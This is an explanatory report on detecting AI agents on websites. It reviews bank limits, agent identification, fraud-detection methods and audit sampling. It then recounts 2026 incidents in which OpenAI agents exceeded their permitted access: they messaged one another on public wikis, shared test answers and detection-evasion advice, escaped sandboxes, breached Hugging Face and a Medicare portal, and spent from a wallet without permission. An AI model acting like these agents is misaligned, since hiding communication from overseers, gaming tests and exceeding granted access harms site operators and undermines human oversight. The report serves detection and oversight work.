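Amazon has a commercial interest here because it sells its own AI shopping tools, including one that buys from other companies' websites, though Amazon says this tool identifies itself and lets brands opt out.

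### Limits set by banks

Banks responded more cautiously to agents that could move money. Maynard reports that JPMorgan blocked outside agents from customer accounts on 13 October and that other banks set limits within the same week:

| Bank | Limit |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan | Keeps outside agents out of retail accounts |
| Citi | Restricts outside agents |
| Schwab | Stops agents that try to move clients' money |
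| Bank of America | Requires human approval before money leaves an account |

Maynard's employer sells tools for managing such traffic, so the summary has a commercial purpose. The summary cites an Axios report that large US banks had found outside agents in customers' accounts, and that some of these agents appeared to do more than the customer had asked. The banks could not easily confirm this, because an agent that signs in with the customer's password looks authorised and the bank never receives the customer's instructions to the agent.

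The first three limits depend on recognising the agent. Requiring approval for every transfer is the best of the four against silent agents, because the bank doesn't need to know who started the transfer. But the approval request has to reach a person. The agent at the telecom carrier got through the second login check, and Instinct works with the user's stored email credentials, so a code sent to an inbox may reach the agent first.

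Several banks are moving towards read-only access for agents. This prevents transfers, but an agent can still act elsewhere on what it has read. Maynard also notes that many useful actions, such as changing an address or redeeming a reward, are neither reading nor moving money.

### A duty to identify agents

Platforms have a good case for requiring identification. They must deal with the errors, disputes and attacks that come through their websites, and a verified name lets them slow down or exclude one faulty agent without affecting other visitors. The district court accepted that Amazon had spent far more than $5,000 responding to Comet, including many hours of staff time on tools to detect and block it. Honest identification would have saved much of that effort.

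A signature prevents attackers from damaging an agent provider's name and could reduce accidental blocks. Maynard reports that shoppers complain about agents that can't finish a purchase, usually because a website's defences blocked automation in general rather than that agent in particular. But identifying an agent also makes it easy to exclude, and the platform may be a competitor. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that Perplexity called Amazon's lawsuit an attempt to block Comet because agents don't look at advertising. Small developers would face extra work, and anyone who runs an agent at home would have to publish a key somewhere.

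Users have interests on both sides. Anna would benefit if her order history marked which choices her agent had made, as GitHub's logs do for Copilot. But the shop might also block her or show her higher prices because she uses an agent. People who rely on an agent because they find websites hard to use would lose the most. In the Perplexity case, the Knight First Amendment Institute and the ACLU urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

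The case for requiring agents to identify themselves is strongest when they change something, such as by signing in, posting, ordering or paying. Wrong or unwanted actions do the most harm there, and a signature that covers the submitted form would give both the principal and the platform useful evidence. The case is weaker for reading public pages, where identification mostly lets the website treat some readers worse.

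A duty limited to actions would work better if platforms also had to justify excluding an agent that identifies itself and behaves properly. Otherwise, providers that identified their agents would risk exclusion, while those that didn't would keep their access. Attackers would ignore the duty, so platforms would still have to judge unsigned sessions by their behaviour.

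## Which methods from fraud and bot research carry over

A platform that has to judge unsigned sessions by their behaviour can draw on two decades of fraud research into fake ad clicks, fake social network accounts and purchases with stolen cards. Many of the methods from this research work by detecting software. That was a reasonable shortcut when hardly any customers used programs to shop, but now a customer's agent is automated too. PYMNTS's *Bots Run the Internet. Now Someone Has to Run Them* (2026) lists rapid browsing, automated form entry and fast checkout as former signs of an attack that are now standard behaviour for agents.

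*Measuring and Fingerprinting Click-Spam in Ad Networks* (Dave, Guha and Zhang, 2012) calls a click "click-spam" if the advertiser pays for it and the user has no real interest in the advertiser's site, whether or not the click is automated. This includes clicks by malware, by people who click for money, and by people who click because a page confused them. It would not include a click by an agent on a hotel advertisement because its user needs a hotel. Methods that look for a lack of interest or for dishonest profit should therefore carry over better than methods that only look for software.

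### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how many requests a website accepts from one source in a given time. Websites use it against crawlers that overload their servers and against programs that try thousands of passwords. It relies on abusive visitors sending requests faster than customers do.

Many crawlers can still be distinguished from people by the timing of their requests. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) describes the Community Science Institute in Ithaca, New York, which publishes water-quality data. Over 20 days, an estimated 80–95% of its traffic came from AI crawlers and other bots, enough to slow the server for human visitors. The bots' requests were more frequent and regular than a person's. The paper's tool, Logrip, groups internet addresses by range, so a crawler that uses many neighbouring addresses still counts as one source.

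A rate limit that lets customers through will usually let their agents through too, because browsing agents make requests more slowly than people do. In the shopping tests by Xu and Li, the median gap between requests was 3.2 seconds for agents, 0.6 seconds for people and 0.4 seconds for conventional bots. The median visit spread its requests over 44 seconds for agents, 39 seconds for people and about 4 seconds for bots.

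Fraudsters have also learned to stay below such limits. Nagaraja and Shah (2019), in *Clicktok*, estimate that at half a cent per click, three to five fake clicks a day cover an attacker's costs. A limit low enough to stop this fraud would also block ordinary users.

Rate limits can also restrict the wrong visitors. Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026) reports that 99.3% of a sample of Muse's requests came from cloud infrastructure and content delivery networks. The figure is from DataDome, a bot-protection company that counted 29.1 million requests from Muse in 12 days. If thousands of people's agents share a few address ranges, a limit per range counts their requests together, as if they came from one visitor.

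Limiting particular actions makes more sense. The security vendor Cequence advises websites to reserve rate limits and extra verification for payments, changes of payee and changes to account control, according to Help Net Security. A rail company could, for example, accept no more than three orders per account per hour. That rule applies equally to people and agents, and it would also limit an agent that keeps buying the same ticket.

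### Sequences of clicks

A clickstream is the time-ordered list of a visitor's clicks on a website. In *You Are How You Click* (2013), Wang, Konolige and colleagues used clickstreams to find fake accounts on Renren, a large Chinese social network. The method assumes that real users do many different things on the site, while fake accounts concentrate on the few actions that serve their purpose, such as making friends and spreading spam.

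A longer version of the study, Wang, Zhang and colleagues' *Clickstream User Behavior Models* (2017), supports this with data on 5,998 ordinary accounts and 9,994 fake ones that Renren had banned. Among ordinary users, 76% of clicks were for viewing photos and almost none were for friend requests, which made up 41% of fake accounts' clicks. Both groups shared content and sent messages at similar rates, so a cap on messages would not have separated them.

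The detector compares the clickstreams of every pair of accounts, links similar accounts in a graph, and divides the graph into clusters. It labels a cluster as good if it contains any of a small number of accounts known to be genuine, and treats the remaining clusters as suspicious. On the Renren data, it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of real users and missed fewer than 4% of fake accounts. It also found previously unknown attacks on Renren and LinkedIn.

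The assumption that concentrated activity signals abuse does not hold for agents. An agent sent to buy a train ticket opens only the timetable and the checkout, and a detector trained on human customers could easily mistake this pattern for abuse. In Xu and Li's recordings, people had the most varied mix of events, bots were generally more repetitive, and agents often fell in between.

Clickstream models also need a lot of data per account. The ordinary Renren accounts averaged 976 recorded events and the fake ones 101, whereas the web agents in *HANSEL* took about 12 steps per task. Lugoloobi and colleagues identified AI models from their actions, but accuracy was poor with only ten events, and the classifiers failed on unfamiliar harnesses.

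The graph method could still be useful because it needs only examples of good behaviour. A platform could add sessions from known, well-behaved agents to those examples, so that the agents' clusters count as good too. It could then look for large groups of accounts that behave alike and match neither customers nor those agents. The Renren study is too old to have tested this. A fraudster could also try to hide in the new clusters by using the same agents.

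### Comparing a fleet of visitors

Some traits show up only when a platform compares many visitors. At the telecom carrier described earlier, a fleet of cloud browsers was identifiable because almost all of them updated to a new version within 48 hours, while customers took about two weeks. People update when they restart their computers or get tired of the reminder, but a company that runs cloud browsers can replace the software on all its machines at once.

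We can estimate how unlikely this would be among ordinary customers. If they switched at an even pace over 14 days, one in seven would have the new version after two days. For 20 customers who update independently, the probability that all of them have it by then is

*(1/7)^20 ≈ 1 in 80 quadrillion*.

A large employer can also update thousands of computers overnight, so a sudden jump proves that the computers are managed together, not that they are automated. The carrier also had other evidence, such as the date the stream first appeared.

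The platform has to separate the suspicious traffic from other traffic before it compares the two. If the fleet made up 5% of all visits, the new version's overall share two days after the release would be about 18% instead of 14%, a difference that is easy to overlook. The platform could group sessions by network, sign-in pattern or date of first appearance, and then compare how quickly each group updates.

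Fleet comparison suits the current market because a few providers run most of the agents. Rijo (2026) reports in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* that Meta and OpenAI sent 89% of the agent requests that HUMAN Security counted in October. But the method cannot detect an agent in Anna's own Chrome, which updates when Anna's Chrome does. A provider could also weaken the method by staggering its updates over two weeks. Time of day cannot replace it as a signal, since DataDome found that Muse's daily traffic followed its users' activity instead of a crawler's schedule.

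Fraud researchers also compare browsers to find ones that misreport their version. Kalantari, Zaeifi and colleagues (2024) worked with a large financial company on *Browser Polygraph*, which is designed to detect account takeovers, in which a thief signs in with stolen details. These thieves often use special browsers that imitate the victim's. Browser Polygraph groups browsers by a small set of technical properties and flags a session if its properties do not match the reported browser. The check takes about 6 milliseconds and one kilobyte of data.

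The same check could catch cloud agents that send contradictory data. It would miss an agent that uses a genuine browser under its real name, just as it misses thieves who use genuine browsers. It also needs retraining, which new browser versions made necessary after about three months.

### Decoys

A decoy is something a genuine visitor has no reason to click. *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (2016) describes "bluff ads", which contain irrelevant text or images. Someone who clicks many of them is probably not interested in what they advertise.

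Dave and colleagues sent some people who clicked on a real advertisement straight to the advertiser's site and showed others a delay page, where they had to wait a few seconds or click a link to continue. The researchers assumed that uninterested visitors would give up more often than interested ones. They also ran a nonsense advertisement with the same settings to estimate how many uninterested visitors got past the delay page.

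If the network shows both advertisements equally often, the estimate is

*share of interested clicks = g₁ · (l − l′) / (n · g₂)*.

Here *n* is the number of clicks that went straight to the site, and *g₁* is the number of buyers among them. Of the clicks that got past the delay page, *l* is the number on the real advertisement, *g₂* is the number of buyers among those, and *l′* is the number on the nonsense advertisement.

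Suppose 2,000 clicks go straight to the site and 60 of them lead to a purchase. Another 2,000 go to the delay page, where 800 get past it and 36 lead to a purchase. The nonsense advertisement sends 200 clicks past its own delay page. Subtracting those 200 from the 800 leaves 600 interested visitors, of whom 6% bought something. Of the direct visitors, 3% did, so about half of the direct clicks were genuine (60 · 600 / (2,000 · 36) = 0.5). This is an estimate for the whole advertisement and does not show which clicks were spam. Dave and colleagues note that nobody can determine a user's intent conclusively without asking.

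Agents could make this estimate useless. Suppose a fraudster replaces the uninterested half of both groups with agents that buy nothing. The agents all wait through the delay page, so 1,600 clicks now get past it. They also read the text, so the nonsense advertisement gets no clicks. The formula then gives 60 · 1,600 / (2,000 · 36) = 1.33, meaning that 133% of clicks would be genuine. An advertiser would notice that this is impossible, but with fewer agents the estimate would be wrong and still believable.

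Nagaraja and Shah used a different decoy against malware that records a user's clicks on advertisements and later replays them to earn money. The advertising network uses a script in the browser to add a pattern of bait clicks, which it does not bill for. If the pattern appears again, malware has probably copied it. This method detected 95% of fake clicks, with at most 30 false alarms per million clicks. It does not reveal browsing agents, because they have no reason to replay a user's old clicks.

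Honest agents may click on decoys too, so a click may mean only that the agent was careless. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) tested agents on websites with a single dark pattern, a design that steers visitors towards a choice they would not otherwise make, such as buying insurance that a shop has ticked in advance. The agents fell for the dark pattern 41% of the time. *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?* (Stöckl and Nitu, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which agents clicked on deceptive pop-ups 86% of the time.

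A decoy's construction also affects which agents click on it. In *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a subscription button in the page's code in all ten runs but never clicked on image banners that were links. None of the agents clicked on a button the researchers drew into the image, but they responded when the researchers placed a real button over it. These agents mainly read the page's code, and one that works from screenshots might well click on the drawn button.

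A website could exploit this by putting a link in its code that people cannot see on the page. Kang and colleagues point out that agents which read code may act on hidden content, but neither they nor the advertising studies tested hidden decoy links. Screen readers for blind people also read the code, so the website would have to hide the link from them too, and an agent that uses the accessibility tree would then probably miss it.

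### Advertising clicks that end in bookings

Advertisers usually pay for each click, so advertising networks try to filter out clicks that should not count. The Media Rating Council, a US organisation that accredits measurement companies, sets standards for this filtering. Its *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025) explains that the Council's rules cover "invalid" traffic instead of "fraud" because fraud implies intent, which can't always be determined. According to Google's *Description of Methodology*, the Council has accredited the way Google Ads counts clicks.

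Stöckl and Nitu tested whether agents click on advertisements. They built a hotel booking site with a banner and a sponsored listing, then gave four agents ten tasks such as "Book a romantic luxury holiday for me". Each agent did every task ten times. Three were Browser Use with different models, and the fourth was OpenAI's Operator.

| Agent | Clicks on the banner | Clicks on the sponsored listing | Bookings through the banner |
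|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use with GPT-4o | 59 | 12 | 56 |
| Browser Use with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 | 0 | 51 |
| Browser Use with Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29 | 3 | 29 |
| Operator | 47 | 20 | – |

The Browser Use agents clicked the banner 147 times, and 136 of those clicks led to a booking. A filter that discards every automated click would have discarded all 147, although a real hotel would have gained the guests it was paying to attract. The conversion rate on a real website would probably be far lower, since most of the tasks told the agents to book and they had only one site to choose from. The models are also old now.

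Agents' clicks may not show that an advertisement persuaded anyone. In Stöckl and Nitu's tests, 90–100% of runs ended with the same low-priced hotel when the task asked for something cheap. After they replaced the text banner with an image, GPT-4o's banner clicks fell from 59 to 18 and its clicks on the sponsored listing rose from 12 to 44. An advertiser who saw only the click counts might conclude that customers' interest had shifted from one hotel to another.

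Agents also get past filters that remove visitors who leave immediately. In Digiday's *Marketers face dilemma around rising bot and AI web traffic*, David Dweck of the media agency GoFish explains that they can do this by adding items to a basket or signing up for a newsletter. His clients then paid to show more ads to software. They responded by targeting narrower audiences, which raised the average price per thousand views by 20%. This is one agency's experience, but three other buyers told Digiday of similar problems.

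A filter that looks for traces of automation software would apparently miss much of the fraud and discard clicks from some customers' agents. Spider Labs' *75.0% of Bot-Classified Ad Clicks Lacked Basic Browser Automation Signs* (2026) analysed 62.8 million clicks that the company's own product had classified as bots. Three quarters showed no basic sign of browser automation. A few large Spider Labs customers influenced that figure, and the median customer's share was 46%. The analysis also assumes the product's classifications are correct.

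Examining publishers' earnings is more promising. Dave, Guha and Zhang argue in *ViceROI* that click fraud, as a business, has to bring a higher return than running a website honestly. They therefore look for publishers (websites that earn money by showing advertisements) with unusually high returns. This reasoning holds whether people, scripts or AI agents do the clicking. However, an outside auditor would need the advertising network's data, and a publisher popular with customers' agents might also earn more than usual.

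*Clicktok* can also look for repeated timing without bait. It arranges clicks in a table *O*, with one row per source and one column per time interval, and factors it into two smaller tables, *O = HW*. One contains a few basic timing patterns and the other records how strongly each pattern contributes. A recurring pattern suggests that malware is copying real users' clicks. The method caught about 81% of fake clicks in attacks that used few clicks per source. Nagaraja and Shah collected the genuine clicks between 2015 and 2017, so it is unclear whether many copies of one agent would now have similar enough timing to cause false alarms.

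The advertising industry has not settled how to count agents' clicks. The Media Rating Council's *MRC Existing Guidance on AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026) lists agentic AI among the uses that need additional requirements. Zagorski, whose company DoubleVerify sells services for checking advertising traffic, argues in *Advertising's Next Audience Isn't Human* that the term "invalid traffic" no longer fits agents that act for real people. Digiday's *When bots look like buyers* reports that a few advertisers are already withdrawing spending because publishers lack a clear way to separate agents from people. Advertisers would avoid part of this dispute if they paid per booking instead of per click.

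### Payment risk

Banks and shops use a model to score the risk of each payment from details such as the amount, the shop, the device and the delivery address. A high score leads to a refusal or an extra check. Many of these details help show whether the customer is behaving as usual. Kalantari and colleagues describe a similar check at sign-in, which compares the visitor's browser with those the account has used before.

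Anna's cloud agent would do badly on such tests. It uses an unfamiliar browser in a data centre and may fill in the checkout form in under a second. A thief who gave her password to the same kind of agent would produce the same signals, so the score wouldn't distinguish the two cases. A familiar browser doesn't prove much either. Criminals traded over 80 million stolen profiles on Genesis Market before the FBI shut it down in 2023.

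Signals that don't depend on how the visitor browses should carry over better, such as a new payee, an unfamiliar delivery address, or an account that tries twenty different cards. Repeated failure is another, and it exposed the password attack that used an agent's name. Help Net Security also describes a consumer brand where behavioural analysis blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts in 31 days. About 82% of that traffic scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection. These are a vendor's figures, and they don't show how often such systems refuse purchases by customers' own agents.

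Scores for stolen cards also don't cover an agent that pays a fraudulent shop with its principal's permission. *ScamWorld* (2026) gives agents tasks on scam and legitimate websites, and separately asks them whether a website is fraudulent. It also counts the tasks they complete on legitimate sites, so an agent can't do well by refusing everything.

Many sensitive actions also involve no payment for a bank to score. In DataDome's sample, 8.9% of Muse's requests went to sensitive pages such as logins, payments and shopping carts, and forms made up 81% of these.

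### False alarms when agents are rare

Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms if most visitors are people. Suppose agents account for 2% of a website's 100,000 sessions, and a detector recognises 99% of the agents but wrongly flags 1% of the people. It flags 1,980 agents and 980 people, so about a third of its flags are wrong.

In general, with a base rate *b*, a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*,

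*share of flags that are correct = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)*.

The base rate can change quickly. Digiday reports that "AI agentic searches" rose from 0.3% to 2.5% of visits to the British retailer John Lewis within a year. If these were all agent sessions, the share of flags that were wrong would have fallen from 77% to 28% with the same detector. The false-alarm rate matters just as much, and the test of *FP-Agent* included too few people to rule out a rate of nearly 3%. At that rate, the detector would flag 2,940 people in our example, more than the number of agents.

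Detecting click fraud was often easier because fraud was so common. If 30% of 100,000 clicks were fake, Clicktok's timing method would catch 24,300 of the fakes and wrongly flag about 77 genuine clicks, based on its published error rates. If only 0.1% were fake, it would catch 81 and wrongly flag about 110.

Kalantari and colleagues report that Browser Polygraph flagged 897 of about 205,000 sessions at the financial company over four and a half months. Within 72 hours, criminals had used 2% of the flagged sessions for an account takeover, nearly five times the 0.43% rate for all sessions. These percentages imply that the flagged sessions included only about 18 of roughly 880 takeovers. Because so few flags led to a known takeover in that time, a flag can justify an extra question at login but not the closure of an account.

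A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first check's mistakes. Applied to the 2,960 flagged sessions in our example, another detector with the same error rates would flag 1,960 agents and only 10 people. In practice, two detectors may make the same mistakes. Someone who dictates text and uses an unusual browser could look like an agent to both.

Detecting an agent also doesn't show whether it did anything unwanted. If 1% of agent sessions included an unwanted action, about 20 of the 1,980 correctly flagged sessions would include one. Someone would still have to find those sessions, and an action log is more useful for that than another fingerprint.

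### Sampling an action log

A company whose agents carry out thousands of actions a day can't have a person read the whole log. It can draw a random sample instead. If a share *p* of all actions is improper, the probability that a sample of *n* contains at least one is

*P = 1 − (1 − p)^n*.

If one action in 1,000 is improper, a reviewer who checks a sample of 500 entries has only a 39% chance of finding at least one. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 2,995 entries, or about 5,990 if the reviewer recognises only half of the improper actions. Finding no improper actions in 500 entries is therefore weak reassurance, because the improper share could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence.

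The formula assumes that the entries are independent, but improper actions may come in clusters, for instance because one faulty update affects every booking on a certain day. Taking 500 entries from 500 sessions is then better than taking them from ten long sessions. Sampling also cannot find actions that the log omits.

Reviewing high-risk actions first finds more improper actions than sampling the whole log if improper actions are concentrated in the high-risk group. Suppose a log of 100,000 actions contains 100 improper ones, and 80 of these are among the log's 5,000 payments, orders, posts and deletions. The improper share of this group is 1.6%, so 186 randomly chosen entries are enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A random sample of 500 from the group would contain eight improper actions on average, compared with 0.5 in a sample of the same size from the whole log.

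The advantage disappears if the reviewer chooses the wrong group. High-risk actions make up 5% of this log, so the method helps only if they include more than 5% of the improper actions. If the group contained only two improper actions, a sample of 500 from it would have an 18% chance of finding at least one, lower than the 39% chance for a random sample of the whole log. A reviewer could easily miss the mailing list in the train example this way, because few people would count ticking a box as a high-risk action.

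A reviewer may also reasonably prioritize by harm, checking every payment above 1,000 euros before any cookie banner, even if improper consents are more common. But a review limited to high-risk actions can't estimate how often agents misbehave overall. A sensible compromise is to spend most of the review time on high-risk actions and the rest on a random sample. With 100 random entries a month, the company would have a 63% chance of finding at least one improper action after ten months, and it might learn which actions to add to the high-risk list.

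A program can also select which entries to review. Advani's word-frequency classifier, described earlier, caught about seven times as many false success reports as a random sample of the same size would have.

### Verdicts

| Method | Built against | Assumption | Evidence with AI agents | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Crawlers, password guessing | Abusers send more or faster requests | Agents leave longer gaps between requests than people, and cloud agents may share address ranges | Yes for crawlers and limits on particular actions; no for recognising agents |
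| Models of click sequences | Fake accounts | Abusers concentrate on a few actions | Agents also concentrate on their task, and models transfer poorly between harnesses | Partly, with new training data and long histories |
| Fleet comparison | Browsers that lie about their version, coordinated accounts | Independent people differ from one another | Exposed a fleet at a telecom carrier; no published error rate | Yes for large cloud fleets; no for agents in the user's own browser |
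| Decoy links and advertisements | Click fraud | Interested visitors ignore irrelevant content | Agents often fall for deceptive designs, and their clicks depend on how the page is built | Weakly; a click may reveal careless software but not fraud |
| Filtering of invalid clicks | Fake advertising clicks | Automated visitors are not customers | In a mock hotel site, most banner clicks by three agents led to bookings | No if it looks for automation; probably yes if it looks for unusual profits |
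| Payment risk scores | Stolen cards and accounts | Customers use familiar devices and thieves hurry | Mostly vendor data; fast checkout is now normal for agents | Partly; payee, address and failed attempts remain useful, but speed and device much less |

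## How outsiders found hidden agent activity in 2026

In late August 2026, independent researchers discovered that AI agents had filled DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers, with messages to one another. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. A day after the researchers published their findings, OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. OpenAI was both the agents' principal and their provider, so it was in a better position than anyone to watch them, but the public learned about them from researchers who had only the website's records.

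### The DseWiki investigation

Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published their report, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, on 4 September. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, describes how the search began. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, the researchers wondered whether other agents had left traces on the internet. They asked the language model Kimi K3 which kinds of software might let an agent leave text, and its suggestions included old wiki software. They then used a script to examine each kind.

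Willison gives this timeline:

- 11 May: agents post test links on another wiki
- 24 May: they begin posting on DseWiki
- 2 June: a moderator notices the posts and removes them as spam
- 16 June: activity surges, with about 13,000 edits over the next week
- 22 June: activity stops
- 1–2 July: agents make a last burst of edits on a different topic

Many of the pages had been deleted by the time the researchers arrived. The researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history, which stores earlier versions of each page, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents had exchanged answers to timed tasks and advice on avoiding detection. They had also got around limits on what they could send to the web, partly through a gateway blind spot of the kind described earlier.

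The agents' messages on the wiki did not show what OpenAI had told the agents to do. Willison believed the assignment was a test of web research, while Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) said it was probably a test of hacking ability. The messages fit Willison's explanation better because they covered subjects such as construction wages.

### Attributing the edits to OpenAI

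A clue supports attribution to OpenAI if it would be likelier with OpenAI's agents than with anyone else's. In terms of odds,

*odds after the clue = odds before · P(clue | OpenAI) / P(clue | someone else)*.

The most obvious clue was the users' names. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that about half of the users gave themselves names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OAIResearchMar26". But anyone can type such a name, and another company's model might choose it because its training data contains a lot of text about OpenAI. The number of these names is also weaker evidence than it seems, because agents running the same model with similar instructions will tend to choose similar names.

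The posts share phrases and subjects, which suggests that they have a common source. The agents also concentrated on the kind of technical questions that AI companies use to train and test models. This suggests that the source is an AI developer, but the evidence doesn't identify which one.

The speed of the edits shows that software made them. At 13,000 a week, the agents saved an edit every 47 seconds, day and night. A simple spam program could edit that fast too, but it would not discuss the moderator's deletions and tell others where to find a backup copy, as one of these agents did. The agents were easy to tell from people because hardly anyone used the site. At its usual rate of 20 edits in ten years, DseWiki would have received about 0.2 edits in six weeks.

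Von Arx and colleagues traced 98.5% of the edits to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies. Suppose there was an 80% chance that OpenAI would use Azure for such a run, and a 20% chance that another possible operator would. The Azure link would then multiply the odds of OpenAI's involvement by four, raising a 50% estimate to 80%. The thousands of edits from Azure don't each count as separate evidence, because the operator probably chose the cloud only once.

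The visits from OpenAI are stronger evidence. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI network addresses appeared in the site's records on 21 June, the day before the editing stopped. Agents had edited the wiki on 26 of the preceding 30 days, according to noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to*. If each day had independently had a 4 in 30 chance of being quiet, the eight quiet days from 23 to 30 June would have had a probability of

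*(4/30)^8 ≈ 1 in 10 million*.

The editing therefore did not stop by chance. OpenAI's staff may have shut the agents down after seeing the wiki, or the run may have ended on schedule. Alternatively, the agents may have belonged to another company, and someone who noticed the names may have alerted OpenAI. That seems a less natural explanation for repeated visits to an obscure German wiki, but the site's records do not rule it out.

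Two people familiar with the matter soon told Seetharaman and Satter that the agents were OpenAI's, and the company referred to the case in a 5 September statement as one "where our agents wrote to several internet sites".

### Edits, posts and saved revisions

Published counts of the agents' activity on DseWiki vary. Seetharaman and Satter report more than 15,000 edits, SiliconANGLE about 17,000 posts, and Ars Technica 18,000 messages under 3,700 names. Another count is 14,591 saved revisions.

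These figures probably measure different things. A wiki logs an edit each time someone saves a page, but one edit can contain several messages. Wiki software may also discard the text of old versions but keep their log entries, which would leave fewer saved revisions than edits. The highest count is only 23% above the lowest, so it matters little which one is used. The researchers published their data, and Willison turned it into a searchable database, so anyone can repeat the count.

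### Can AI models repeat the investigation?

*How good are slop vestigators* (2026) gave twelve AI models the wiki's logs and asked them to work out what had happened. The models had up to two hours and no web access. Their score depended 70% on how many of the human researchers' findings they reported and 30% on the quality of their summary.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, 51.5%, although in several runs it refused to continue and an older model took over. More time helped some models a lot. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29% after ten minutes and 48.6% after two hours. The human report served as the answer key, so a model that found something the researchers had missed got no credit for it.

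OpenAI's models were much worse than others at attributing the agents to an AI company. To test whether these models were protecting OpenAI, the experimenters replaced "OpenAI" and "GPT" in the logs with "Anthropic" and "Claude", and the Azure addresses with Amazon's. OpenAI's models did about as badly on the altered logs, with no statistically significant sign of loyalty. An auditor who uses AI to read logs should still use models from more than one company.

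### Further websites

Others began looking within hours of the report. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, a German AI researcher, gave the published data to an AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and recurring phrases, as Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes. A group of volunteers called Swarmchasers soon reported likely agent activity on at least 14 websites. Von Arx and colleagues added ten sites to their own report, some of which may also be on the Swarmchasers' list.

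Most of the new sites had only a few posts. Axios reported on 10 September that volunteers had not traced most of them to any company, and that much of the activity lacked independent confirmation. By then, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki by name.

A matching name or phrase is good evidence only if the website's records show that the post is older than the report. Since 4 September, anyone has been able to copy the names from the published data, as a joke or to blame OpenAI.

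Some discoveries came from places other than wikis. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University that showed tens of thousands of requests for a single news page. The recorded addresses contained the agents' queries to an FBI crime database and somebody's access key. Researcher Kenneth DeGraff linked this activity to the agents and found that they had used exposed keys to collect crime figures. The database was meant for the public, and the agents did not break into confidential FBI records.

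Nolan also reports nearly 30 edits on a high school teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July, and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a question on cancer statistics in Iowa. So few posts would be hard to find on a busy website for anyone who didn't already know which names or phrases to look for.

A website's operator has records that volunteers lack. On 5 October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and sent Wikimedia's servers millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026), in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, notes that Wikimedia, not OpenAI, discovered and reported the activity, and that the attack on the tool failed.

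### The Hugging Face breach

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were a separate group taking part in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model with reduced safeguards. The agents communicated through channels they were not supposed to use, gained internet access and entered other organisations' systems.

The most important events took place between 7 and 13 July. According to Willison, OpenAI discovered the attack on 19 July. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) writes that OpenAI realised its models were responsible only after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI says it began working with Hugging Face immediately and made its own disclosure the next day.

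The delay was much longer for the agents' internal message board. Not For Private Gain reports that the agents had used the board since 12 May and that OpenAI erased it in early July. The agents found another way to communicate three days later. Hugging Face could see an intrusion into its own systems but not messages inside OpenAI.

### Who noticed first

The DseWiki moderator was probably the first outsider to notice activity by OpenAI's agents on the wiki, nine days after they began posting. The moderator reasonably treated the edits as spam but did not identify their source. The researchers recognised the posts as the work of AI agents almost three months later.

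A tester who watches network traffic can find hidden activity much faster. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, unusual traffic revealed the agents' activity on the third day. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, so at most about 16% of runs included at least one. The comparison is useful, but the institute's test was far smaller than a company's training programme.

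Once a company knows what to look for, it can find old incidents in its own logs. After the Hugging Face breach became public, Anthropic disclosed breaches of its own on 30 July and then stopped testing its models on cybersecurity problems, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. OpenAI's review of the Hugging Face breach also found more cases in which agents had escaped their test environments, according to CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies*.

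Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".

| Case | Agents | Who noticed or disclosed it | Delay |
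|---|---|---|---|
| DseWiki | OpenAI, apparently in training or testing | A moderator noticed spam; researchers later recognised agents | 9 days; about three months |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI, in cybersecurity tests | Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI recognised its role | OpenAI found out 12 days after 7 July |
| UK AI Security Institute | Agents in the institute's test | Unusual traffic gave them away | Third day |
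| Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July | Unclear |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | The government learned of the breach in September | About three months |
| Wikimedia | OpenAI, according to Wikimedia | Wikimedia | Unclear |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | OpenAI, in testing | OpenAI | 67 to 96 days |

The last row concerns a payment that an OpenAI model made on 26 June. Of these cases, it is the most like the train purchase, because the agent spent money without permission. The testers had not given the model the wallet it used, and doubts about whether using the wallet was acceptable appear more than once in the model's written reasoning. OpenAI had a record of that reasoning for over two months before anyone there noticed the payment in September.

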